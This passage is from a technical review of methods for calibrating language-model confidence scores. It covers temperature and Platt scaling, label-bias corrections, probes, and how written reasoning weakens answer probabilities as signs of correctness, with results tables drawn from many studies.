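Turn B has the higher raw score because its rivals are further behind, but the number of rivals matters more at the higher temperature. Despite the reordering, the fall in AUROC from 0.644 to 0.623 was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

The fixed score for missing pieces must also have affected the fitted temperature. If all 23 other pieces had scored 20 below the top one, a temperature of 16.5 would have left the top piece with a probability of only 0.13. The average of 0.531 was possible because the missing pieces were given much lower scores than that. The temperatures of 2.5 and 16.5 do not show that models became more overconfident between 2022 and 2026, because they come from different tasks with different numbers of options, and the second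 depends partly on a score the researchers had to choose.

### Stated probabilities in the puzzle game

Poelitz and colleagues say in their abstract that the model's stated probabilities are better calibrated than raw token probabilities and better at separating right from wrong placements. The first claim is well supported, but the AUROCs for the second are 0.648 and 0.644, and their appendix reports no significant difference (p = 0.41). The stated probabilities also did not beat the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.253. Their practical advantage is that they can be used without token log-probabilities, which the researchers could not access for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

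The overall AUROC of 0.648 for GPT-4.1's stated probabilities may partly reflect higher confidence on a set of turns where the model was also more accurate. On 228 of the turns, which the researchers selected from early puzzles for a study with human participants, its accuracy was 36% and its AUROC was 0.5. Its accuracy on the other 326 turns was about 65%.

Another experiment suggests why confidence was so uninformative. The researchers varied whether the intended piece had no look-alikes or several. With more look-alikes, accuracy fell sharply, but the stated probabilities became only slightly more spread out. When the pieces were shown as images, the model's top choice changed on 38% of turns, usually to a look-alike. The probability it gave its top choice fell by 0.07 on those turns and by 0.06 on the others. If token probabilities behave similarly, no temperature can identify these mistakes,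 because the model gives the wrong piece almost the same confidence as the right one.

### Predicting whether an agent will finish its task

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found an even larger gap between correcting the scale of a score and gaining information from it. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, carry out tasks that took several steps. At each step, they recorded several confidence scores and treated each as a forecast of whether the whole task would succeed. They judged the forecasts by

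$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\bigl[y\log F_t + (1-y)\log(1-F_t)\bigr], \qquad w_t = \frac{2(n-t+1)}{n(n+1)}$$

where $F_t$ is the forecast at step $t$ of $n$, and $y$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is at most zero, and higher is better. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. Early steps count most, and in a three-step task the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

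The confidence that the model stated in words was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but it succeeded on only 44% of 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. Platt scaling turned the three values into 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. This raised the log score by 5.67 nats, while AUROC fell by 0.010. The recalibrated forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than always forecasting the success rate.

Forecasts of complete certainty account for most of the 5.67 nats. The study capped probabilities at 0.999999, so a failure after a forecast of 1.00 had a log loss of 13.8 nats. With a cap of 0.99, the loss would have been 4.6 nats. Temperature scaling could not have made the same correction, because dividing the log-odds of a yes-or-no forecast cannot move it across 0.5. At best it would have pushed these forecasts down towards 0.5, which is still above the success rate.

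The researchers tested token probabilities separately. One score averaged the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote in a step, and the other covered only the tokens that specified its action. They also used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine information from several documents. The table gives the log scores before and after Platt scaling.

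| Benchmark | Tokens included | AUROC before | Log score before | Log score after | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Whole step | 0.594 | −0.453 | −0.433 | −0.436 |
| StrategyQA | Action only | 0.543 | −0.921 | −0.436 | −0.436 |
| Tau2-Bench | Whole step | 0.543 | −1.641 | −0.687 | −0.687 |
| Tau2-Bench | Action only | 0.567 | −4.712 | −0.685 | −0.687 |
| HotpotQA | Whole step | 0.588 | −1.201 | −0.673 | −0.679 |
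| HotpotQA | Action only | 0.538 | −2.517 | −0.676 | −0.679 |

Recalibration improved all six log scores, in one case by 4 nats, but none beat the constant forecast by more than 0.006 nats. Scores based on entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, did little better. The most informative score on any benchmark was stated confidence on StrategyQA, which had an AUROC of 0.70 and beat the constant forecast by 0.011 nats after recalibration.

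The AUROCs also changed slightly, with the largest change for actions on HotpotQA, from 0.538 to 0.575. Raghu and colleagues attribute such changes to their fitting method, in which they split the tasks into two halves and recalibrated each half with a curve fitted on the other. Averaging over steps is another possible cause, because they computed AUROC from one average per task, and applying a curve to each step before averaging can change how the averages rank.

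These weak results provide little evidence about how well the probability of a single answer predicts whether that answer is right. The scores were averaged over many tokens, most of which did not state an answer, and were used to predict an outcome that might be dozens of steps away.

### A separate temperature for each token

The temperatures in the puzzle and agent studies would be more useful if they also worked on new tasks, where labelled answers may not exist. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature is poorly suited to new tasks. Only a few of the tokens in a response state facts or answers, so a temperature fitted on all the tokens mostly reflects those that don't.

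Their method adds a small network that reads the model's last hidden state, the activations from which it computes the logits, and predicts a temperature for each token. The training loss pushes the top token's probability up when that token is right, and pushes the probabilities towards an even spread over the vocabulary when it is wrong. The researchers fitted the network on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4 and tested it on other benchmarks. The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column is calculated from the model's accuracy.

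| Benchmark | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, single temperature | ECE, per-token | Brier score, per-token | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The single temperature, fitted on the same instructions, barely helped. Per-token temperatures carried over much better. The corrected probabilities beat a constant forecast on MMLU for all three models in the study, on TriviaQA for two and on TruthfulQA for none.

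A temperature that varies between questions can improve or worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, but Xie, Chen and colleagues did not report AUROC, which measures that ranking. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the per-token method had a slightly lower ECE than the single temperature (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), so it may have lost some of the information about correctness in that case. The test was also not entirely blind, because the researchers adjusted one setting of the loss after seeing its effect on MMLU and TriviaQA.

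### When the wrong temperature makes calibration worse

A temperature fitted on the wrong data can increase overconfidence. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the four models that Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned. They fitted two temperatures for each model, one on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and one on multiple-choice questions from the same sources as the test.

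| Model | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE | Temperature from matching questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 1.98 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 6.44 | 0.056 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the Alpaca temperature was below 1, so it raised their confidence on questions where they were already overconfident. For Mistral, it was above 1 but still much too low. Only OLMo's Alpaca temperature worked about as well as the matched temperature. Alpaca differs from an exam in both subject and format, so this is a harder test than moving from one multiple-choice exam to another.

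Smaller differences between calibration and test data can also make a fitted temperature unreliable. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which describes models trained to make decisions, fitted temperatures on a separate calibration set. For its fine-tuned Qwen models, many of these temperatures were below 1 and did not carry over well to the benchmark of interest, so the paper replaced every temperature below 1 with 1. With this rule, temperature scaling still raised the benchmark's Capability score by 6.7 points for Gemma 4 31B and by 10.0 points for Gemma 4 12B. The same rule would have left Llama's and Vicuna's ECEs unchanged in the Alpaca experiment.

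Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model instead, with an objective that encourages less concentrated probabilities. After training on Alpaca, the four models had ECEs between 0.038 and 0.105 on the multiple-choice test. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and its ECE varied widely between training runs (mean 0.149, standard deviation 0.121). The researchers also chose the training settings by their ECE, and the figures they list for that choice are identical to the test results, so the method may have benefited from the test questions in a way that the temperature fitted on Alpaca did not. A single temperature fitted on matching questions gave a lower ECE than this method on all four models.

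Other recent work also favours fitting the correction on the task itself. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a temperature for every combination of model and dataset, and argues that this is a necessary part of adapting a model. *Baszta* (2026) reaches a similar result for a Polish safety classifier. For an early version, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on the original data left macro F1 (classification performance averaged over categories) at about 0.22 on a new test set. For a later version, temperatures fitted on 172 examples from the new set raised macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.70 on the remaining 348. These temperatures came from the new data, although the paper describes this as temperature scaling that transfers.

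Fitting a temperature on data from the same task cannot add information that the scores lack. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), temperatures fitted on each task lowered ECE for nearly every model and task. Several of these temperatures reached the highest value allowed, which flattened the probabilities of models whose confidence carried little information.

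### Fitting a temperature without labels

A team with access to a pretrained model may be able to fit a temperature for a new task without knowing the answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's, which tend to be well calibrated.

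Questions on which the two models choose different answers push the fitted temperature too high. Suppose there are two options, and the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.3 to the one the post-trained model prefers. At any finite temperature, the post-trained model gives that option more than 0.5, so the match is closest at infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues therefore leave such questions out.

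On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, this method reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperatures fitted with labels reduced it only to 0.098, perhaps because dividing the labelled questions among so many subjects made those fits noisy. The pretrained model can also come from another developer. With Gemma as the target, the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

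Leaving out the disagreements also creates a bias, because two models are more likely to agree when the answer is right. Suppose the pretrained model gives 0.6 to its answers on 100 questions and is right on 60. The post-trained model agrees with 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so 77% of the shared answers are right, but the method still uses 0.6 as the target confidence. If the post-trained model is right on 12 of the other 30 questions, its overall accuracy is 66%. A confidence of about 0.6 on every question would then be too low where the models agree and too high where they disagree. These errors would partly cancel, leaving average confidence only about 6 points below accuracy. ECE can therefore look good even though the scores ignore disagreement, which is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

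*BaseCal* (2026) takes confidence directly from the pretrained model instead of using that model to fit a temperature. One version avoids running both models by training a small layer to convert the post-trained model's hidden states into the pretrained model's. The two versions had the best calibration among unsupervised methods in 29 of 30 comparisons.

These methods depend on the pretrained model's confidence being a good indicator of whether the post-trained model's answers are correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested that assumption on five Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. On all five datasets, the pretrained model's confidence scores did poorly compared with counting how often repeated samples gave the same answer.

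## Models that give the same answer to almost every question

Temperature scaling never changes which answer a model picks, so it cannot improve the accuracy of a model that picks the same answer every time. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026), the open chat model Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 logic questions whose right answers were "true", "false" and "unknown" in equal numbers. It got 33.3% right, no better than guessing. But its scores for the three labels still varied with the right answer, and adding a separate fixed number to each label's score raised its accuracy to 60.2%.

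The questions used made-up words so that general knowledge could not help. In one of them, Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto and every joto is bright, and the model has to decide whether Ivo is bright. The question also contains irrelevant rules about other made-up categories. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

### Adding one constant per label

The researchers gave each label $y$ a score $s_y(x)$, the sum of the token log-probabilities for the complete answer (the label followed by a closing tag).

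The model's uncorrected answer is the label with the highest score. The corrected answer is the label with the highest value of $s_y(x) + c_y$, where the constant $c_y$ is the same for every question. The researchers chose the constants on a separate set of questions by minimising

$$\sum_y \bigl(q_c(y) - \pi_y\bigr)^2$$

where $q_c(y)$ is the share of questions that get label $y$ after the correction and $\pi_y$ is the share for which $y$ is right. They had to know that each label was right for a third of the questions, but not for which ones. Adding the same number to all three scores changes nothing, so they fixed one constant at 0 and searched a grid of values for the other two.

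In the following example, the right answer was "true".

| | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before correction | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | 0 | 3.25 | 1.55 |
| Score after correction | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

The raw score for "unknown" is 2.40 higher than the score for "true". The constants cancel a lead of up to 3.25, so "true" ends up with the higher score. The useful information is in how large the lead of "unknown" is compared with its lead on other questions. The order of the raw scores is almost useless, because "unknown" comes first on nearly every question.

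Matching the label mix cannot raise accuracy by itself on a balanced test. If the predictions had nothing to do with the right answers, the expected accuracy would be

$$\sum_y q_y \pi_y = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_y q_y = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

whatever the shares $q_y$ of the predicted labels. A model that always answers "unknown" and one that picks labels at random both get a third of the questions right. Any reliable gain beyond that must come from differences in the scores.

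### Results by model and task

Yan and colleagues also tested three sets of questions in ordinary English. ProofWriter has deduction problems like the synthetic ones, and FOLIO has problems in first-order logic. In ANLI, the model must decide whether one text follows from another. People wrote its examples to make earlier models answer incorrectly. For the synthetic questions, the researchers fitted the constants on one wording of the rules and tested them on another. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

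| Task | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic logic | 0.333 → 0.381 | 0.333 → 0.570 | 0.333 → 0.602 |
| ProofWriter | 0.333 → 0.559 | 0.333 → 0.653 | 0.334 → 0.678 |
| FOLIO | 0.324 → 0.472 | 0.335 → 0.565 | 0.348 → 0.638 |
| ANLI | 0.389 → 0.434 | 0.478 → 0.571 | 0.638 → 0.638 |

On the synthetic questions, the correction fixed 371 of the 9B model's wrong answers but also made 102 of its right answers wrong. By these counts, the corrected model was right on about 69% of the questions whose answer was "unknown" and about 56% of the others. The 2B model gained little on the synthetic questions but much more on ProofWriter. On ANLI, the 9B model already chose among the labels fairly well, and the correction did not help.

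Among other models tested on ProofWriter, OLMo-2-1B rose from 0.362 to 0.566 with the correction, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.333 to 0.477. The correction made no reliable difference to two models from the older Pythia series.

Fitting two constants takes very little data. The researchers drew 25 unlabelled questions at random, fitted the constants, and repeated this 30 times. The 9B model's average accuracy was 0.580 on the synthetic questions and 0.675 on ProofWriter, and all 30 fits improved on the raw scores. On ANLI, where there was nothing to gain, only 6 of the 30 fits helped, and average accuracy fell to 0.620.

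Accuracy was only 60% to 68% on questions with three possible answers, and it fell further on harder versions of the synthetic test, to 51.5% for the corrected 9B model when the rules were inverted. The results support the claim that the scores contained hidden information about the answers, but not Yan and colleagues' stronger claim that the failures masked "intact internal logic".

### Controls for label counts and word matching

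To check that the gains did not come from a better mix of labels, the researchers shuffled the corrected predictions among the questions, which kept the number of each label the same. On ProofWriter, the 9B model's corrected predictions were right 67.7% of the time before shuffling, in the run used for this test, and 33.3% after, with 95% of shuffles between 30.4% and 36.3%. The predictions therefore depended on the individual questions, but shuffling cannot show whether the model reasoned about them or relied on a shortcut.

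A second control addressed shortcuts based on words. The researchers trained a classifier using only which words each question contained, then examined the questions it misclassified.

| Task and model | Questions the classifier missed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic logic, 9B | 645 | 0.468 | 0.594 |
| ProofWriter, 9B | 576 | 0.366 | 0.651 |
| ANLI, 4B | 660 | 0.377 | 0.583 |

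The synthetic result is weaker than its gain of 26 percentage points suggests. The classifier missed most of the questions whose answer was "unknown", and always answering "unknown" would have been right 46.8% of the time. The corrected classifier was 13 percentage points more accurate than that.

The filter is also fairly weak. The classifier got only 355 of the 1,000 synthetic questions and 340 of the ANLI ones right, close to what guessing would achieve, so removing the questions it got right eliminated few that word matching can solve. Its poor accuracy is evidence against simple word shortcuts, but more complex shortcuts remain possible.

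### Where the right answers were lost

Yan and colleagues compared accuracy at three stages between the model's internal activations and its final answer. They trained a probe on the activations just before the label, using labelled questions in the original wording. They then measured how often the right label had the most probable first token and how often it had the highest score for the complete answer. The figures are for the reworded synthetic questions.

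| Model | Probe | First token | Complete answer | Complete answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.661 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| 4B | 0.774 | 0.552 | 0.333 | 0.570 |
| 9B | 0.830 | 0.568 | 0.333 | 0.602 |

They conclude that information is lost twice, first when the output layer turns the activations into token scores and again when the log-probabilities are added up. But accuracy can fall without losing information. Suppose "true" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "unknown" has 0.3. If the closing tag has a probability of 0.02 after "true" and 0.5 after "unknown", the complete answers have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.15, so "unknown" scores higher. If the tag's probability after each label is the same on every question, it adds a constant to that label's score, which the correction can remove.

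For the 4B and 9B models, the corrected scores for complete answers did slightly better than the uncorrected first-token scores, so summing the token log-probabilities had kept much of the information that seemed lost. Correcting the first-token scores in the same way would show whether summing lost any information.

Differences in answer length do not explain the collapse. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens changed nothing, and the 9B model's accuracy stayed at 0.333 when the labels were A, B and C. The format did affect accuracy, which was 0.496 without any correction when the prompt also listed the options. Across 20 combinations of prompt and label words, accuracy averaged 0.383 and reached 0.563 at best.

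Reward training can create constant offsets, but it cannot be the only cause here, because the pretrained version of the 9B model also had this problem. It scored 0.604 by first token but only 0.361 by complete answer, and the correction raised the complete-answer score to 0.586.

The first drop, from activations to token scores, could have two causes, which *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) distinguishes for questions with two labels. The model's choice then depends on a single number, the margin

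$$m(x) = u^{\top} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the final vector of activations and $u$ is the difference between the output layer's weights for the two label tokens. If the margin ranks the questions well but an offset puts all of them on the same side of zero, a constant can fix the answers. If a probe finds the answer but the margin has an AUROC near 0.5, the output layer is reading the activations in the wrong direction, and no constant will help.

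Qwen3.5's recovery suggests that an offset caused much of its failure. Pythia-12B may have the other problem, because a probe reached 0.652 on ProofWriter while the corrected scores reached only 0.335.

However, a probe can also learn part of the task from its training labels. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, probe accuracy on synthetic questions rose from 0.73 with 100 labelled examples to 0.93 with 2,000. Probes trained on random labels stayed near chance, but any classifier trained on random labels would do the same on new questions, so that result doesn't rule this out. The gap between 0.602 and 0.830 may therefore overstate how much information the model's scores left out.

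Other studies use stricter tests. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe passes only if its answer flips when a minimal change to the question reverses the right answer, and if random directions in the activations stay at chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) keeps the activations fixed and replaces the output layer with one from another point in training. This test doesn't need a newly trained classifier, and an improvement shows that the activations contained something the original output layer did not express.

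### Earlier corrections for label bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in its training data. They estimated this bias by replacing the text to be classified with "N/A". For one prompt that asked whether reviews were positive or negative, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for such empty inputs, so a review is classified as positive only if the model's original probability for "positive" is above 0.618. This is equivalent to adding a fixed constant to each label's log-probability.

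The method raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. Zhao and colleagues note that their goal differs from calibration in the statistical sense.

Label scores can also be too low because other wordings take some of the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. They score each option by

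$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic prompt such as "the answer is". For a fixed set of labels, the second term is again one constant per label. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%.

Competition between wordings may not be the main reason that subtracting the generic score works. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition by reversing each question, so that the model always scored the same string. Averaged over eight models, this raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while subtracting the generic score raised it by 2.9. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition cannot change a prediction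 if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the worked example from Qwen3.5-9B, the three complete answers together have only 3.5% of the total probability, so competition could still change the prediction. Subtracting a constant would correct for this only if the other wordings took a similar share on every question.

Later work changed how the constants are estimated, because "N/A" is not always neutral. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that when both the question and its proposed answer are "N/A", a model may treat them as matching. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. Subtracting each label's average score over a batch of real, unlabelled questions instead raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. About ten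 questions were enough for this method to work well.

In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) used the method closest to Yan and colleagues'. They chose one weight per label so that the average label probabilities matched a known mix of labels. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, this raised FlanT5's average accuracy from 45.2% to 78.5%, compared with 79.4% for weights chosen using the right answers. Yan and colleagues mainly add the comparison with probes and the controls for label counts and word matching.

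Label corrections often fail to repair a collapse. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 cases in which models had collapsed onto one label, including four of seven for Qwen3.5. Subtracting a generic score repaired four of the 45. These tests used different prompts and did not match a known label mix, so they do not contradict the ProofWriter results. They do show that a collapse can have causes that these corrections do not remove.

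### When the label mix is unknown

The correction needs a good estimate of how common each right answer is. Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OTTER*, show when knowing the mix is enough. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate for one mix of labels, and a new set of questions differs only in that mix. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

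and the logarithm of the last fraction is a constant for each label. They prove that assigning labels to match the new mix then gives the best possible predictions, even if the old mix is unknown. Nobody has shown that Qwen3.5's scores were accurate for any mix, so the theorem does not guarantee that its corrected answers are the best available.

All of Yan and colleagues' test sets were balanced. When they assumed a slightly wrong mix of answers, correction still raised the 9B model's accuracy by at least 24 percentage points on the synthetic questions and 29 on ProofWriter. A large error would be much more harmful. If 90% of the questions had the answer "unknown" and the constants were fitted for equal thirds, the corrected 9B model would get about 68% right, assuming it kept its accuracies of 69% on "unknown" questions and 56% on the rest. The uncorrected model would get about 90%.

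It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which situation applies. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) describes the same problem in models that match images to class names. A class may receive low scores because the model is biased against its name or because few images belong to it, and either cause appears in the scores as a single constant for that class. The paper's method uses the images to choose between the two explanations.

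### Why better answers are not yet calibrated probabilities

In the worked example, rescaling the raw scores over the three labels gives "unknown" a probability of 0.86, and rescaling the corrected scores gives "true" a probability of 0.64. Neither figure has to match how often such answers are right. Multiplying every score and constant by five would leave the predictions unchanged, so the label mix would match equally well, but the probability of "true" would rise from 0.64 to 0.99. Matching the label mix therefore cannot determine the scale of the probabilities. Determining it requires recalibration on questions with known answers.

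It is also unclear how well the corrected scores would rank answers for selective answering. Yan and colleagues measured whether the corrected label was right, but did not test whether answers with a larger lead over the next label were right more often. This lead is an obvious confidence score to test, and a few hundred labelled questions would be enough for a rough estimate of its AUROC.

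## Answers given after written reasoning

Yan and colleagues made their models answer without written reasoning. Current models often reason in writing first, which usually makes them more accurate but changes what the probability of the final answer measures. If the reasoning ends with "so the area is 24", the model will almost certainly answer 24, even if that is wrong. The probability then mainly measures how well the answer agrees with the text before it, and is a much weaker sign of whether the answer is right. The same can happen when a model explains a grade before giving it.

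In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The probability that the model ends up answering $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before answering. Suppose it has a 60% chance of writing reasoning that concludes the area is 24 and a 40% chance of writing reasoning that concludes it is 18, and that it then repeats its conclusion with a probability of 0.999. Overall, the model answers 24 about 60% of the time. But someone who runs it once and looks at the answer's probability will see 0.999 in either case. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes, $P(r \mid x)$,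 and the final probability leaves that out. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about a question and uncertainty about an answer given the reasoning behind it.

Some of the missing uncertainty shows up in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), these probabilities strongly predicted correctness on mathematics and logic problems. Written reasoning is one of the cases where the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration.

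In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when text-only models settle on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer's probability. They kept only cases where the reasoning raised this probability substantially. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across three models and four datasets, this jump came on average nearer to the middle of the reasoning than to its end. The text after the jump barely changed the probability, even where it appeared to check the answer.

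Changing numbers in the reasoning produced a similar pattern. gpt-oss-20b's answer changed in 39% of runs when the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to the jump, but in only 5% when they left that text intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it.

### Measuring the effect on ranking

Welch and colleagues tested four models on four datasets. Oxford-IIIT Pet involves identifying the breed of a cat or dog, OK-VQA requires outside knowledge, MMMU-Pro has expert-level exam questions, and MathVista has mathematics problems with figures. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step. The researchers also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a variant its developer had trained to reason. They calculated confidence as the product of the answer's token probabilities, excluding the reasoning tokens.

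The scores were judged by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as a user discards the least confident answers. The ratio depends only on how the score ranks the answers. For example, if the only wrong answer out of four has the second-lowest score, the user has to discard two answers to remove the error, whatever the exact scores are.

| Answers discarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
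|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, random order (average) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate, perfect order | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate, this score | 25% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The ratio divides the improvement over random order by the improvement that a perfect order would bring:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{0 - 8.3 + 25 + 25}{0 + 25 + 25 + 25} = 0.56$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one, and negative for one worse than random. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that the ratio correlates almost perfectly with AUROC.

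The next table gives the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 (79.3%) | 0.231 (76.2%) | 0.120 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 (55.9%) | 0.241 (52.1%) | 0.110 (56.0%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.450 (38.1%) | 0.123 (46.0%) | 0.357 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.432 (63.6%) | 0.219 (70.4%) | 0.011 (80.3%) |

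On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right much more often, but its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding its mistakes. Welch and colleagues do not give AUROCs, but their figures are enough to calculate them. They report the AUGRC, which is the share of all questions that the user both accepts and gets a wrong answer to, averaged over every possible rejection rate. With an error rate of $e$,

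$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUGRC} - e^2/2}{e(1-e)}$$

Prompted reasoning lowered the AUROC on pet breeds from 0.79 to 0.55. On MathVista, the AUROC was 0.67 for direct answers and 0.46 for the reasoning-trained model, whose wrong answers tended to have slightly higher scores than its right ones.

Reasoning may correct the mistakes that are easiest to detect and leave only the hard ones, but that cannot explain the result for pet breeds, where accuracy fell slightly. InternVL3-9B is an even clearer counterexample, because its accuracy on MathVista hardly changed (63.7% to 62.6%) while its ratio fell from 0.747 to 0.153. Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.08 and 0.64, and worsened the ECE of the answer probability in 13 of them.

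### Exceptions on MMMU-Pro

The damage was less consistent on MMMU-Pro, where the answer is a single letter. After prompted reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability had a ratio of 0.123, while the entropy of the same token distribution had a ratio of 0.376. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because software may store several top probabilities as exactly 1 while the entropy still reflects the tiny probabilities of the other tokens. On the other three datasets, entropy was no better than the answer probability.

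For the reasoning-trained model, one measure even improved. Monte Carlo sequence entropy draws several samples, each with its own reasoning, and averages the negative log-probabilities of their answers:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(a_k \mid x, r_k)$$

With ten samples, its ratio on MMMU-Pro was 0.556, compared with 0.447 for direct answers. Averaging may help because the score no longer depends on how strongly a single piece of reasoning supports its answer. But on MathVista the ratio fell from 0.440 to 0.036. The measure also ignores whether the samples agree, so ten different answers with a probability of 0.999 each would count as near certainty.

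### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues stress that reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones. This would worsen the ranking of answers by confidence only if the rise also varied between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, or if the scores saturated.

Their other results suggest that one source of such variation is how often the reasoning mentions the final answer. Answers mentioned more often tended to have higher probability, even among wrong answers. Reasoning length does not explain this pattern, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence. For each of 200 MathVista problems, they also asked the model to reason and answer several times in one conversation. From the second round on, the log-probability of its answer was close to zero.

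To test whether the mentions matter, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA answers from Qwen3-VL-8B whose reasoning contained the final answer. They replaced every exact mention of that answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recalculated the answer's probability. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy was 57.7% throughout. The model's direct answers to these questions were 59.7% accurate.

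| Reasoning before the answer | Ratio, answer probability | Ratio, token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct answers) | 0.498 | 0.481 |
| Complete | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.210 | 0.137 |
| Answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.329 |

Hiding the answer raised the ratio for the answer probability from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so most of the increase came from hiding the answer itself.

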